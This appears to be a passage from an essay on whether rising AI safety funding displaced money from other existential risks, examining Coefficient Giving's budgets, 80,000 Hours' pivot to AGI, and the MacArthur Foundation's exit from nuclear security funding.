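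Pandemic prevention's gain of $10 million doesn't rule out displacement. Suppose that without the new interest in AI safety, AI safety funding would have stayed at $20 million and pandemic prevention funding would have risen to $45 million, perhaps because of an outbreak. The extra $100 million for AI safety then cost pandemic prevention $15 million, a displacement rate of 0.15. If pandemic prevention would have stayed at $20 million, the rate was −0.1. The grant records would be the same in both cases, because they don't show what funders would otherwise have done.

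New money seems to have eased the competition between causes at Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that Good Ventures' available assets had grown by roughly 50% since the end of 2023, and that the organization would therefore spend more on all its causes. Berger still described some budget decisions between worldviews and funds as zero-sum, but nearly every fund had a larger budget in 2026.

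It is less clear how much of this growth is due to AI. Coefficient Giving takes the risk from AI more seriously than it did and wants to act sooner, but it also expects the AI boom to make many donors richer, which is a separate cause of growth. An investor who made a fortune from AI shares might give some of it to malaria charities without ever having worried about extinction. Coefficient Giving has made a similar link on a small scale, as it will pass on any shares it receives from its charitable investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets.

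Plans made before a change can suggest what would have happened without it, but they can be badly wrong. In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because his staff might spend their time helping to start organisations that could use more money later. By September, AI grants were on track to nearly triple. Anyone who used his warning as the baseline would conclude that something in those six months had added hundreds of millions of dollars, but the staff may have found more good grants than they expected.

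### 80,000 Hours turns to advanced AI

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on helping people work on the arrival of AGI. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but had continued to cover many others. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) argued that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of the organization's staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also argued that people could still influence AGI before governments settled the laws and norms around it, and that 80,000 Hours had too few writers and researchers to cover AI safety well along with everything else.

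80,000 Hours' *What 80k programmes will be delivering in the near-term* set out what would change:

| Programme | Plan after the decision |
|---|---|
| Articles | no new ones on subjects unrelated to AI safety; old ones stay online |
| Podcast | about 80% of episodes on AI, up from about 40% |
| Career advice | a higher bar for people who mainly want to work on something else |
| Job board | probably fewer jobs in global health, climate change and animal welfare |
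| Headhunting | no change, since it already concentrated on AI |

80,000 Hours acknowledged that other areas would be "more neglected" as a result, and suggested that someone else could start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security. It also explained why the trade-off varied between programmes. Adding a job outside AI to the job board takes little away from its AI listings, so the displacement rate is near zero. But a writer who spends a month on an article about nuclear war can't spend that month on one about AI, so the rate for articles is close to 1.

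80,000 Hours was growing. It had the equivalent of about 37 full-time staff and contractors in 2024, and its *Half-year update* for late 2025 reported 50 primary staff. So it could have expanded its AI work while keeping a few writers on other subjects. Instead, it chose to stop producing new articles on those subjects, so its work on them fell in absolute terms as well as a share of the total.

The podcast could focus more on AI without releasing fewer interviews on other subjects. It released 76 interviews in 2023 and 2024, so if 40% were about AI, about 23 a year were about something else. At 2024's rate of 45 interviews a year, the new plan would leave only nine on other subjects. But the team was also considering three episodes a week. If a fifth of those were about other subjects, there would be about 31 a year, more than before. That may be optimistic, since the expansion was meant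 to cover AI.

Many readers objected when 80,000 Hours (2025) posted the announcement on the EA Forum. One, who worked on AI full-time, thought a central organisation shouldn't focus entirely on one cause when it was so uncertain which cause mattered most. He also pointed out that about 30% of people in the effective altruism movement say they wouldn't have joined if it hadn't focused on their top cause. The staff agreed that their audience might shrink, but replied that careers differ so much in impact that 80,000 Hours could still do more good overall. They added that they might reach new people worried about AI.

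Another reader argued that if advanced AI was only five years away, the world urgently needed experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecasts. She wanted 80,000 Hours to keep its broad service and start a separate organisation for AI. The staff said they had considered a separate website, but would still have to decide how to use their existing staff, site and contacts. They also said that work on other risks still counted if it helped the arrival of AI go well.

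That reply helps biosecurity more than nuclear risk. The May strategy from 80,000 Hours (2026) includes biological risks that AI makes worse but doesn't mention nuclear war. Someone who wants to prevent an accidental missile launch can still read the old articles, but they will become less useful as treaties expire and employers change.

A student organiser at the University of Chicago said his group would probably stop sending new members to 80,000 Hours for advice, because many of them hadn't chosen a cause. This could affect every field that recruits from such groups. In a 2024 survey of the movement, 59% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important in getting them involved. Another reader preferred the change, reasoning that an adviser with strong views about where people should work ought to say so.

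*80 000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* complained more about how little say other people had in the decision than about the decision itself. A staff member who had reviewed the announcement conceded that it should have shown more awareness of the downsides. The most useful evidence would show whether fewer people now start careers in nuclear security or biosecurity, and whether other advisers, such as Probably Good, have helped the people 80,000 Hours no longer reaches.

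### MacArthur leaves the nuclear field

Nuclear risk is the best test of whether AI safety has drawn funding away from an older existential risk, because the nuclear field lost its largest funder, the MacArthur Foundation, just as AI safety was growing. The foundation estimated that it had provided about 45% of philanthropic funding for independent groups working on nuclear issues.

In 2015 the MacArthur Foundation made nuclear risk one of its Big Bets, large programmes with a time limit and a midway review. It hoped to see a more stable system of nuclear rules by 2025 and broad commitment to a negotiated agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. The foundation's *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls* reports that it gave the field roughly $100 million from 2015 to 2020, then decided at the end of 2020 to leave. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* describes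 a final programme of 52 grants worth about $30 million. The foundation chose the last recipients in June 2022, and the programme ended in 2024.

The MacArthur Foundation explained in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* that it could not see a way to reach its goals in the time it had set. The goals may have been more at fault than the field. Relations between the nuclear powers were deteriorating, and no group of charities could have made governments agree on a treaty by a fixed date. A programme could reduce the chance of war every year without reaching such goals on time.

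Several facts suggest that AI was not the reason. MacArthur made its decision about two years before ChatGPT appeared. It also wound down its other Big Bets, including one on climate change that had given away $458.7 million, according to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*. Valerie Chang, who led the nuclear team, also attributed the decision to the midpoint review in Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*.

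Another large foundation stopped funding nuclear security in much the same way before AI safety was a significant field. ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015) describes a temporary programme that began in 2008 and made its last grants in 2014, the year before Coefficient Giving started funding AI safety. Nuclear work seems vulnerable to time-limited funding, regardless of what else funders might want to support.

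MacArthur did later fund work on AI's present harms, as one of the ten foundations that made a joint pledge to do so in November 2023. Since money is fungible, nobody can say whether any of its share would otherwise have gone to nuclear groups. But the pledge came almost three years after MacArthur decided to leave the nuclear field, and the money wasn't for preventing extinction. At most, AI was one of several causes that benefited from the money freed by ending the nuclear programme.

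### Who filled the gap

Other funders appear to have replaced part of the money. Toma (2022) expected a gap of about $5 million a year after 2023, allowing for new funders such as Longview Philanthropy. MacArthur had given an average of about $17 million a year from 2015 to 2020 and $10 million a year in its final programme. If Toma's gap is what remained after the new funders' contributions, they were replacing at least half of MacArthur's funding.

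The size of the loss depends on which figure one uses. If $17 million was 45% of the field's philanthropic funding, the total was about $37 million a year. Losing all of MacArthur's money would have cut that total by almost half, while a gap of $5 million would have cut it by about 13%. But Toma's figure was a forecast, and she thought replacing MacArthur's money wouldn't be enough, because the field had been short of funds before MacArthur left. She also valued large grants that last several years, which let groups try new approaches. Five small grants adding up to the same amount might not pay for the same work.

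Longview funds work on nuclear war and other existential risks, so some of its nuclear money might otherwise have gone to AI safety or biosecurity. In that case, nuclear work gained at the expense of AI safety, the opposite of the usual complaint. But if Longview's donors gave specifically to prevent nuclear war, the money didn't have to come from other work.

AI funders could also have closed the gap easily, since five million dollars is about half of one per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI in 2026. Its September update gives figures for AI and biosecurity but none for nuclear war, though it may still fund work on nuclear risk. None of this shows that MacArthur's money was diverted to AI safety, but it does show an opportunity cost. If the best unfunded nuclear project would have done more good than the weakest AI grant, moving a little money from AI to nuclear work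 would have made humanity safer.

Work on nuclear risk has therefore lost resources to AI most clearly in career advice. 80,000 Hours said that, because of AI, it would do little or no research on careers in other fields. This loss is small compared with MacArthur's exit, but it could grow if fewer young people enter a field that many senior staff have already left.

### When a few funders support a field

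When one funder provides 45% of a field's money, its decisions can matter more than any trend in public concern. MacArthur's review, set up years earlier to judge a single programme, affected nuclear funding more than thousands of small donors could have by switching to AI. Funding for AI safety and biosecurity may be just as vulnerable to one funder's decisions. Good Ventures supplied up to four-fifths of what Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. One $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, is roughly as much as Coefficient Giving had given to all of biosecurity this year by September.

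A typical Coefficient Giving grant for AI or biosecurity now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. This has made decisions faster, and one $10 million grant went through 12 days after the first conversation. It also means that a project two grantmakers dislike may have few other places to apply.

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) says that global health should become less dependent on any single funder, including Coefficient Giving. It warns that the organization's plans rely on extremely volatile assets and on how much of their value the owners will give away. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) shows how quickly one decision can change the scale of a field. GiveWell committed $418 million in 2025 and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026.

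Having one main funder also makes displacement harder to detect. In any given year, staff could be choosing between an AI grant and a pandemic grant even if spending on both causes is growing. If Good Ventures' investments double in value, its grants for AI, pandemics and global health can all rise together, and if the investments collapse, all three may fall. A researcher comparing the annual totals might conclude that support for one cause encourages support for the others. To tell whether one cause displaced another, the researcher would need to know which proposals staff turned down and why, which funders rarely publish.
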